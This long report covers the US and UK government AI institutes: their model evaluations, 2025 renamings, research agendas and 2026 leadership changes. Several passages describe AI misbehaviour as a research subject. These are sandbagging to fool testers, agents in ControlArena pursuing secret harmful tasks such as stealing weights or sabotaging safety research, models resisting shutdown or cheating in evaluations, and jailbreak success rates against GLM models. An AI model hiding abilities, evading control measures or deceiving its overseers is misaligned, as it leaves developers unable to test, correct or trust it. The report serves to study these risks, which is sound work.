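In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), all four models also scored above 90% on two more mathematics tests. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on the overall scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

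Most of the gap comes from the first three rows of the table. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and in mathematics, but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. Averaging the five subjects hides these differences. The eight-month lag matters little when choosing a model to help with science homework, for example, and only the hacking results are relevant to concerns about cyberattacks.

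The institute says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out choosing tests because DeepSeek's model did badly on them. It also says that two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, contain tasks that are not public. A model may do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the same or very similar questions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but was 34 points behind on PortBench. Training models to do well on the public test could explain this pattern, but PortBench may simply be harder in ways that expose a weaker model.

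However, two of the three results that account for most of the gap have weaknesses. One comes from PortBench, a private test that the institute built itself, and outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair because they can't see them. The other is V4 Pro's hacking score, which is partly an estimate because the institute ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

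The institute ran V4 Pro on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked its set-up by reproducing the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. For tasks that required an agent, it used Inspect, the UK institute's free software.

The finding on cost had changed since September. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after the US institute excluded those that cost much more per token (a word or part of a word) or performed much worse on public benchmarks. The UK institute later found a far larger cost advantage, but it compared V4 Pro with the much more expensive Opus 4.5. The US comparison is sensible for a business that wants the cheapest adequate model, but the UK comparison is more useful for judging how much an attacker would save by using V4 Pro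 instead of Opus.

### Later Chinese models

The institute's next report suggests that its job was not to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Overall, it was about as good as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

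GLM-5.2 also did well on some security tests. The institute tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and none worked, though automated attacks designed for the model had more success against it than against closed American models. It refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when testers gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, which suggests that its safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to what the work could do.

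The comparison of safeguards slightly favours the American models. CAISI tested them as the public gets them, including any filters, but tested GLM-5.2 using a copy on its own servers. It acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's online service might have given different results. Testing a copy was still reasonable, because an attacker would probably use a downloaded one.

Other testers have reached similar conclusions about hacking. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's narrow tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate a somewhat longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Testers often use the same public benchmarks, so these estimates are not fully independent, but they make it unlikely that the US institute has badly misjudged the gap.

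Small differences between scores are less reliable. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint report on Kimi K3 gave it 24% on the same benchmark. The change is nearly three times the standard error, so it was probably due more to how testers ran the benchmark or calculated the score than to chance.

The institute's latest public evaluation, released on 17 September 2026, covered GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

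### How many evaluations has it done?

NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that the institute had carried out "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The institute did not list the evaluations or define what counts as one. The first DeepSeek report, for example, covered three models and could count as one evaluation or three.

| Date | Model | Developer | Scope or main finding |
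|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with the UK | Anthropic | Hacking, biology, software, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1, with the UK | OpenAI | Hacking, biology, software |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind American models and easier to hijack |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind |
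| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | About four months behind in hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK | Moonshot AI | Well behind the best models in hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Most capable open-weight model in hacking |

The institute had published five of these eight reports, including the one described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, when NIST gave its figure of more than 40 evaluations. On that basis, it had published fewer than one in eight. The true share may be lower, because NIST wrote "such evaluations" straight after describing its agreements with developers. If "such" means tests under those agreements, the reports on Chinese models don't count, which leaves two published reports.

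The institute has stopped publishing full reports on American models, partly because developers can negotiate over what it publishes about their unreleased models, an option that makers of open-weight models don't have. The 2024 reports show that American companies sometimes agree to publication, so the agreements can't fully explain the change. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models probably explains part of the shift.

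Reports on Chinese models still contain some information about American ones. The GLM-5.2 report includes ExploitBench scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (57.2%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (38.1%), all tested without the filters that customers face. In the institute's safeguard tests, the American models answered sensitive biological questions less often and in less detail than GLM-5.2 did.

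According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026), the institute reportedly received an order in June 2026 to stop publishing its findings. Three of the eight reports came out after that month, so whatever the order covered, it did not end publication about Chinese models.

### Work before and after June 2025

The institute kept most of its methods when it became CAISI. It still tests unreleased American models, works with the UK, runs the TRAINS Taskforce and writes voluntary guidance. Its agent hijacking research dates from January 2025, before the name change, and formed part of the DeepSeek evaluation eight months later.

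Its choice of subjects changed more. The DeepSeek report measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives (four times as often as American models) and tracked downloads of the models, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These measures are more relevant to the economic and political competition between the US and China, and provide little evidence about whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

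The institute also helps the government and industry use AI. It signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems before agencies adopt them. In early 2026 it asked for advice on making AI agents secure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, responded in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents could make the federal government far more productive if it prepared for the dangers.

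The newer guidance is mostly about measurement, as one would expect from NIST. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on a draft about how to run benchmarks so that others can understand and repeat the results. Another document recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their conclusions. This advice is useful to anyone who tests AI, whether their concern is human extinction or buying a reliable chatbot.

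The institute still works on misuse. Its draft guide on uplift studies, from November 2026, addresses one of the main questions in the 2024 misuse guidance. The institute also agreed to work with the company Scale AI in February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and Scale published the chemistry benchmark DualChem in October 2026, after the institute's second change of name.

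FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

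The institute has also begun to work on what to do when AI systems fail. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, describes the institute's plans and cites the AI Action Plan's call for the government to be ready for such failures. That autumn the institute published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The UK institute had an incident of this kind in July.

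## What did the 2025 renamings change?

Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025, the UK in February and the US in June. The UK institute stopped working on bias and gained a team on crime, but it kept and later expanded its research on the loss of human control over AI. The US institute kept its agreements with developers and most of its methods. Its written duties changed more, because the Trump administration gave it work on foreign AI and told it to resist other countries' regulation.

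### The UK announcement

Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the UK and the US had both refused that week to sign an international agreement at an AI summit in Paris.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute's new name reflected its focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would get a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

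On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy. A separate unit had negotiated it, but the department was now seeking to work with a company whose models its own institute tested.

The press release didn't mention losing control of AI, the AI safety community's main concern, so someone who read only that document could have concluded that the institute had dropped it. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning from Yoshua Bengio's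 international report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI could advance. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute has since relaxed that rule, at least for its comparisons of open and closed models.

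### Had the institute worked on bias?

In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, he went further, saying the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's team had "always focussed on". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the institute's early documents.

When Rishi Sunak launched the institute in 2023, the UK government promised the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. It then listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's first priorities for evaluation, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. Freedom of speech was not on the list, so Kyle ruled out a subject the institute had never taken on.

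The AI Safety Institute also ran experiments on bias. In one, it created profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend a career for each, while varying the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because diplomats and historians earn different amounts, so bias could cost a real user money. In another experiment, they repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images with newer models, and found that the pictures were better but still showed the stereotypes.

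By the time these results appeared in February 2024, the institute was already planning to focus its next studies of social effects on psychology and on what people come to believe. The first technical results, which the AI Security Institute published that May, didn't cover bias. Rumman Chowdhury, its best-known recruit from the field of AI ethics, had left by then. Kyle's announcement therefore mostly formalized a choice made a year earlier, although the institute may have done unpublished work on bias.

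Critics still had a good reason to object, because the government was now excluding the subject. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" by the decision. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. UKAuthority also quoted him on the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told The Independent that the change was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

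Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these risks. Kyle partly addressed this in his letter, writing that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that systems are fit to use. These schemes may well help an employer or a hospital choose a fairer product. But the institute was the part of government with access to unreleased frontier models, so after February 2025 probably nobody in government was testing those models for bias before release.

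The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory as part of a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own weaknesses could be dangerous. This is a stronger argument against giving such models to the armed forces than against the renaming. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what frontier models could do in science, including work that could help someone make a weapon.

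### The research agenda before and after

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, a long account of its plans and a much better test of Kyle's promise than his speech or the press release. In it, the institute described itself as the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research", so it was still using the word "safety".

| Subject | Mandate of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
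|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, with the details withheld |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not a separate subject | Yes, with a new team |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, with a separate strand on AI control |
| Alignment | Not named, though research on safer systems was in scope | Yes, as a separate strand |
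| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Not an evaluation priority | Yes, new for 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |

The institute still planned to study some of AI's social effects. It would track people's growing reliance on AI, whether AI agents trading with one another could destabilise markets, and how changes in the labour market might threaten the economy. Of Birtwistle's three examples, this list included jobs but not inequality or the environment. The institute also planned to study the emotional bonds people form with chatbots. A survey of more than a thousand people had found that most thought AI should not express emotions. Few people would call these topics national security, so the institute was evidently free to interpret its new name broadly.

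The work on crime was more modest than the announcement suggested. Researchers wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a larger set. They put the requests to several models and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and a single exchange, and measured only whether a model complied. The tests couldn't show whether a model's advice was better than what a criminal could find with a search engine, so the team planned experiments with human participants.

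### Did loss of control and alignment survive?

The UK institute continued to work on loss of control after its renaming, and in more detail than before. Its 2023 mandate had one paragraph on the subject, which mentioned models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist attempts to stop them. By May 2025 the institute had separate teams for autonomous systems, control and alignment, each with its own research plan.

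The autonomous systems team was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides an ability or a bad tendency from its testers. The team planned tests for three ways a model could do this. It could recognise that it was being tested and do badly on purpose. It could behave well until it saw evidence that the date was too late for a pre-release test. Or it could misbehave so rarely that a small number of trials would miss it. For example, a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of passing 100 trials undetected.

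The control team, which assumes that a model might be working against its developer, focused mainly on AI agents inside AI companies, where they might have access to important code and computers. The team built simulations of these workplaces and released an early version, called ControlArena, for other researchers to use. In a typical experiment, researchers give an agent an ordinary programming job and a secret harmful one, then measure how often the company's precautions catch the harmful one. The four harmful jobs they chose were stealing a model's weights, stealing other secrets, running an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, and sabotaging safety research.

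The alignment team looked furthest ahead. It wanted ways to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", partly because developers could then use honest systems for further alignment research without fearing sabotage. To do this, the researchers first try to prove that a system must have some property, such as honesty, if its training has run to completion. They call this an asymptotic guarantee. Then they look for evidence that real training gets close enough to completion for the proof to apply.

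Much of this built on debate, Geoffrey Irving's proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate has a known weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest system may be able to construct a misleading argument in polynomial time, while its honest opponent needs exponential time to find the flaw. If the dishonest system's work grows as n² with the size n of the argument, and the honest system's as 2ⁿ, then when n is 50 the first needs 2,500 steps and the second needs about a million billion. The team was optimistic about solving this, but thought a solution might depend on strict assumptions.

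This research is very close to the AI safety community's central interests. On a forum popular with that community, UK AISI summarised the alignment team's view as "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." The trade body techUK (2025) summarised the whole agenda for its member companies as three priorities, one of which was alignment and control.

The agenda was only a plan and didn't show how many people worked on each subject, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute advertised for scientists and engineers to join its control and alignment teams, and said it would do more to reduce risks as well as measure them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has chapters on loss of control and societal impacts. The Alignment Project, the institute's main grant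 programme, invited researchers to work on risks from "misaligned AI systems", according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*.

### Departures and threatened cuts in the US

The US institute's future was much less certain in early 2025. After returning to office in January, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had given the institute many of its tasks. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this didn't abolish the institute. But it had lost much of its official purpose, and nobody had said what the new purpose would be.

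Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), resigned in early February 2025 after a year in the job. Reuters' Dastin reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn, writing that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". She didn't explain why she was leaving. The institute's staff took no part in the Paris summit the following week.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the institute was "gutted". The administration was targeting probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, because agencies can dismiss them more easily than established staff. Since the institute was only about a year old, a large share of its employees were probably on probation. But the report relied on unnamed sources and gave no figure for the institute. The only groups it identified were 74 postdoctoral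 researchers and more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip manufacturing.

Lawfare compared the threatened cuts with the Biden administration's drive to recruit AI specialists. The White House said it had hired 250 by October 2024, and a task force planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. NIST alone was now preparing to dismiss almost as many people as the task force had planned to hire, although many of them worked on chips.

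Axios (2025) reported in early March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one in seven of the number expected. Of these, 42 worked on the chips programme, and it is very unlikely that all of the other 31 worked at the institute. None of the 73 were technical staff, so the institute lost no researchers through these dismissals.

These figures don't include people who resigned. AI specialists could easily find better-paid work, and weeks of reports that they were about to lose their jobs gave them a reason to look for it. Nobody has published a count of the researchers who left the institute that spring. Paul Christiano stayed, though critics would have expected a Trump administration to remove him first.

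### Lutnick's statement

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended four months of uncertainty by announcing that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never censored anyone or issued a binding rule. Lutnick and his UK counterpart both distanced their institutes from policing speech, although neither institute did so.

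The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the institute six tasks, several of which were familiar. The institute would write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security. It would also develop and carry out tests with other parts of the government, including the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

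The US institute was to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but the department didn't define "demonstrable". Testers can show that a model can write a program that breaks into a computer. Nobody can show in advance that people will lose control of a future AI system, but testers can show that today's models have some of the necessary abilities or sometimes deceive their users. Whether the institute could study loss of control therefore depended on how its leaders interpreted the word.

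Two of the six tasks concerned foreign AI. The institute would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign systems and assess international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system or change its behaviour. Methods for finding a backdoor in a Chinese model could also help detect deception in an American one, but Lutnick assigned the institute to look for backdoors only in adversaries' systems.

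The US institute's international role changed most. Under Biden, NIST had based the institute's strategy on the principles that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science. It also planned to bring together other countries' institutes in San Francisco. Lutnick told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The older approach had commercial aims too. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute had talked to allies about creating a level playing field for companies. But a scientist trying to agree on a test with British or European colleagues is in an awkward position if the same office is supposed to oppose their governments' rules.

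Lutnick also made the institute the government's main point of contact with industry for testing and joint research. The institute had dealt with AI developers from the start, so this was a smaller change than it sounded. But an office whose job is to help companies may hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses them.

Some earlier subjects disappeared. In March 2024 Kelly had emphasised reducing the risks of AI models and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Lutnick's tasks for the institute do not include watermarking, and the word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the institute's old name.

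### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan the following month. The plan ordered the institute to study Chinese models and gave it much other work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* counted 17 tasks.

The most important task that the White House's AI Action Plan gave the US institute was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, put this first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), and noted that, according to the plan, the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also gave the institute the job of helping the AI and cybersecurity industries prepare for incidents involving AI, and made recruiting AI researchers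 a priority for NIST and other agencies.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to get involved through federal jobs, guest research posts and work with nonprofits. Ten months earlier, the institute's staff had been waiting to hear whether they would lose their jobs.

But the plan also required NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This requirement applied to NIST's guidance for all kinds of organisations, whereas Kyle had only limited what one institute would study and had moved the work on bias elsewhere in his department.

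### The two changes compared

| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated focus | Serious risks "with security implications" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, and support for American innovation |
| Subjects added | Crime; later, effects on jobs and markets | Adversaries' AI, international competition, opposition to foreign regulation |
| Subjects dropped | Bias and discrimination | Safety as a stated aim; watermarking |
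| Loss of control | Not in the press release, but in Kyle's speech and the research agenda | Not mentioned |
| Staff | No cuts announced; one new team | Director had resigned; NIST dismissed no technical staff in March |
| Powers | Still no power to compel tests | Still no power to compel tests |
| Money | No change announced | No figure given for the institute |

The closest the US came to a financial commitment was a budget proposal to maintain funding for AI research in general, which didn't guarantee the institute any money. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, mentioned the proposal in a comment on the renaming.

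### A safer name or new priorities?

One reading is that both governments kept the work and gave it a name that was easier to defend politically. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took this view of the US change. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to stress what a Republican administration was keeping. It even traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term.

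FedScoop had less at stake but reached a similar conclusion in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, calling the institute's primary role "more or less the same". The article appeared on the day of the announcement, so it could compare only the written duties. The institute later signed agreements with three more developers and continued testing unreleased models, which largely supports the article's conclusion.

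Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote the day after the announcement that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" (Carvao, 2025). He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick had promised in the same statement to free innovators from standards and to hold them to national security standards. By July, Carvao had gone further and described a choice between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability and the other with innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

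"Above all" is too strong, because the institute still looks for dangerous abilities in American models before their release. But Carvao was right about accountability. Since the renaming, the institute has published full reports only on Chinese models, so the American public learns more from it about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of the chatbots most Americans use. The new international role also supports his reading, because the institute had no equivalent duty before.

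In the UK, the first reading is much more convincing. The alignment and control teams kept hiring, and their research plans would have suited any of the nonprofits that helped the taskforce in 2023. The best evidence for a change of priorities is the end of work on bias, which mattered a great deal to the critics but had never been the AI safety community's main concern. If anything, the renaming left safety researchers with less competition from other work at the institute. It isn't known whether ministers chose the word "security" to protect this work, but a minister has dismissed doomsayers while still funding research on superintelligence.

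The treatment of bias in the US is harder to interpret. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium that had advised the institute. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of the consortium's six new working groups would study bias and the limitations of generative AI. Another would study chemical and biological security, which NIST was restarting from the consortium's earlier work. The bias group may study something other than discrimination, such as political slant or measurement errors. But NIST still has a group with "bias" in its name, while the UK institute has ruled the subject out.

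Work relevant to loss of control also continued in the US without much official recognition. For example, NIST features a post on the institute's research blog about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such cheating is an ordinary concern for a measurement agency, but it is also a small example of the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about. This work is less secure in the US than in the UK. A minister would have to close a publicly announced government team and grant programme to end alignment research at the UK institute, while a US commerce secretary could stop the equivalent work without changing the institute's duties.

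## What happened to the US institute's leaders and independence in 2026?

The Commerce Department chose two directors for the US institute in April 2026, and the institute had lost both by late July. In the same period, President Trump gave security agencies the lead on measuring AI models' hacking ability, and White House officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. By November, White House officials were reportedly supervising some of the institute's work. Congress did not have to approve any of these changes, because no law specifically protects the institute.

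### Collin Burns

The department's first choice was Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. Unlike Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, Burns came from the AI safety community.

Much of Burns's research was about how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), he and three colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity, rather than its written output, to find out what it treats as true. Their method looks for a pattern in that activity that is consistent in the way truth is, so that if a statement counts as true, its opposite counts as false.

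At OpenAI, Burns was the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied whether people could train a model more capable than themselves by setting up a similar problem with two existing models. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, even though many of those answers were wrong. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. With a change to the training method, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, though it still fell short of GPT-4's full ability. This is clearly alignment research, and Burns's work on hidden knowledge is relevant to an institute that needs to know whether a model is concealing something from its testers.

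### Two accounts of his removal

Accounts differ on whether Burns briefly held the job or never fully started it. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported that he had been pushed out, after four days in the job.

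The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a gentler account on 23 April. It reported that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

| | Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | The White House | The Commerce Department |
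| Burns's position | Director, asked to resign | Chosen as director, still joining |
| Reason | His previous job at Anthropic | None, except that the department wanted "a different direction" |

The two accounts of Burns's position are compatible, since someone four days into a government job is usually still completing paperwork. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave the institute, then corrected its article. The correction brought the story closer to the department's version, in which he had not really started there.

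The accounts differ more on who made the decision and why. The Post relied on unnamed sources, but its version, unlike the department's, explains why the department would choose a director and replace him within days. The department is also unlikely to have overlooked his most recent employer. If the White House was surprised, the department had most likely not cleared the appointment with it.

### Was the objection to Anthropic or to safety research?

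The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since early 2026. Talks had broken down over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified work, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it, as SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term it normally uses for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court.

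If the Post's sources were right, the administration rejected Burns for having worked at Anthropic, but other parts of the government wanted the company's technology. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and Mitchell cited a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. Axios found that by 1 May the White House was moving towards a reconciliation with the company.

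None of these accounts mentions an objection to Burns's research, and his alignment work at OpenAI doesn't seem to have caused him trouble. The administration also continued to employ Paul Christiano, who was much better known for warning about AI and had helped oversee Anthropic as a member of its trust. The reported objection to Burns concerned a former employer, whereas Christiano's critics in 2024 had objected mainly to his beliefs.

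The two are difficult to separate completely, because the Pentagon's original objection was to Anthropic's safeguards. At the end of April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company. An official who believed that might distrust anyone who had chosen to work there, and many of Anthropic's safety researchers chose it because they agreed with its views on risk.

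A director who tests a former employer's models has a conflict of interest, especially if he still owns shares in the company. That would have been a more respectable objection, but no report suggests that the White House raised it, and governments can usually manage such conflicts, as the UK did with Ian Hogarth's. The exact motive may not matter much to a safety researcher at Anthropic who is considering a government job.

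### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall was a more conventional choice. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* lists Fall's earlier posts as director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, an assistant director in the White House science office and acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. None of these jobs was in AI safety, but he had learned from them how the government runs scientific programmes.

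The institute had signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within two weeks of the announcement that Fall would take over. A department spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms. The institute therefore still had an agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

The department then deleted a web page describing the three new agreements and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The agreements stayed in place, but the deletion was an early sign of disagreement over how much the institute should say in public.

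On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. It gave no reason, though one official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. But in April a department spokesman had called Fall the institute's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

The official also said that NIST director Arvind Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so he must have begun almost immediately. This suggests that the department had known for some time that Fall was leaving, but not that it had planned his departure from the start. By 13 October Fall had become a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

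Raman became acting director as well as head of NIST. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November. There has been no sign of an appointment since.

The institute continued its technical work during the vacancy, publishing its joint test of Kimi K3 and its evaluation of GLM-5.3 after Fall resigned. But testers can't take over a director's job of negotiating with the companies, arguing for money and objecting when another agency takes over the institute's work, and Raman had the rest of NIST to run.

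### The executive order of 2 June

The most important of these arguments began while Fall was still in charge. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new process for the government to examine advanced models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the main responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

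Those three had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask the government whether a new model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners, who could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had it.

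The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the process could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

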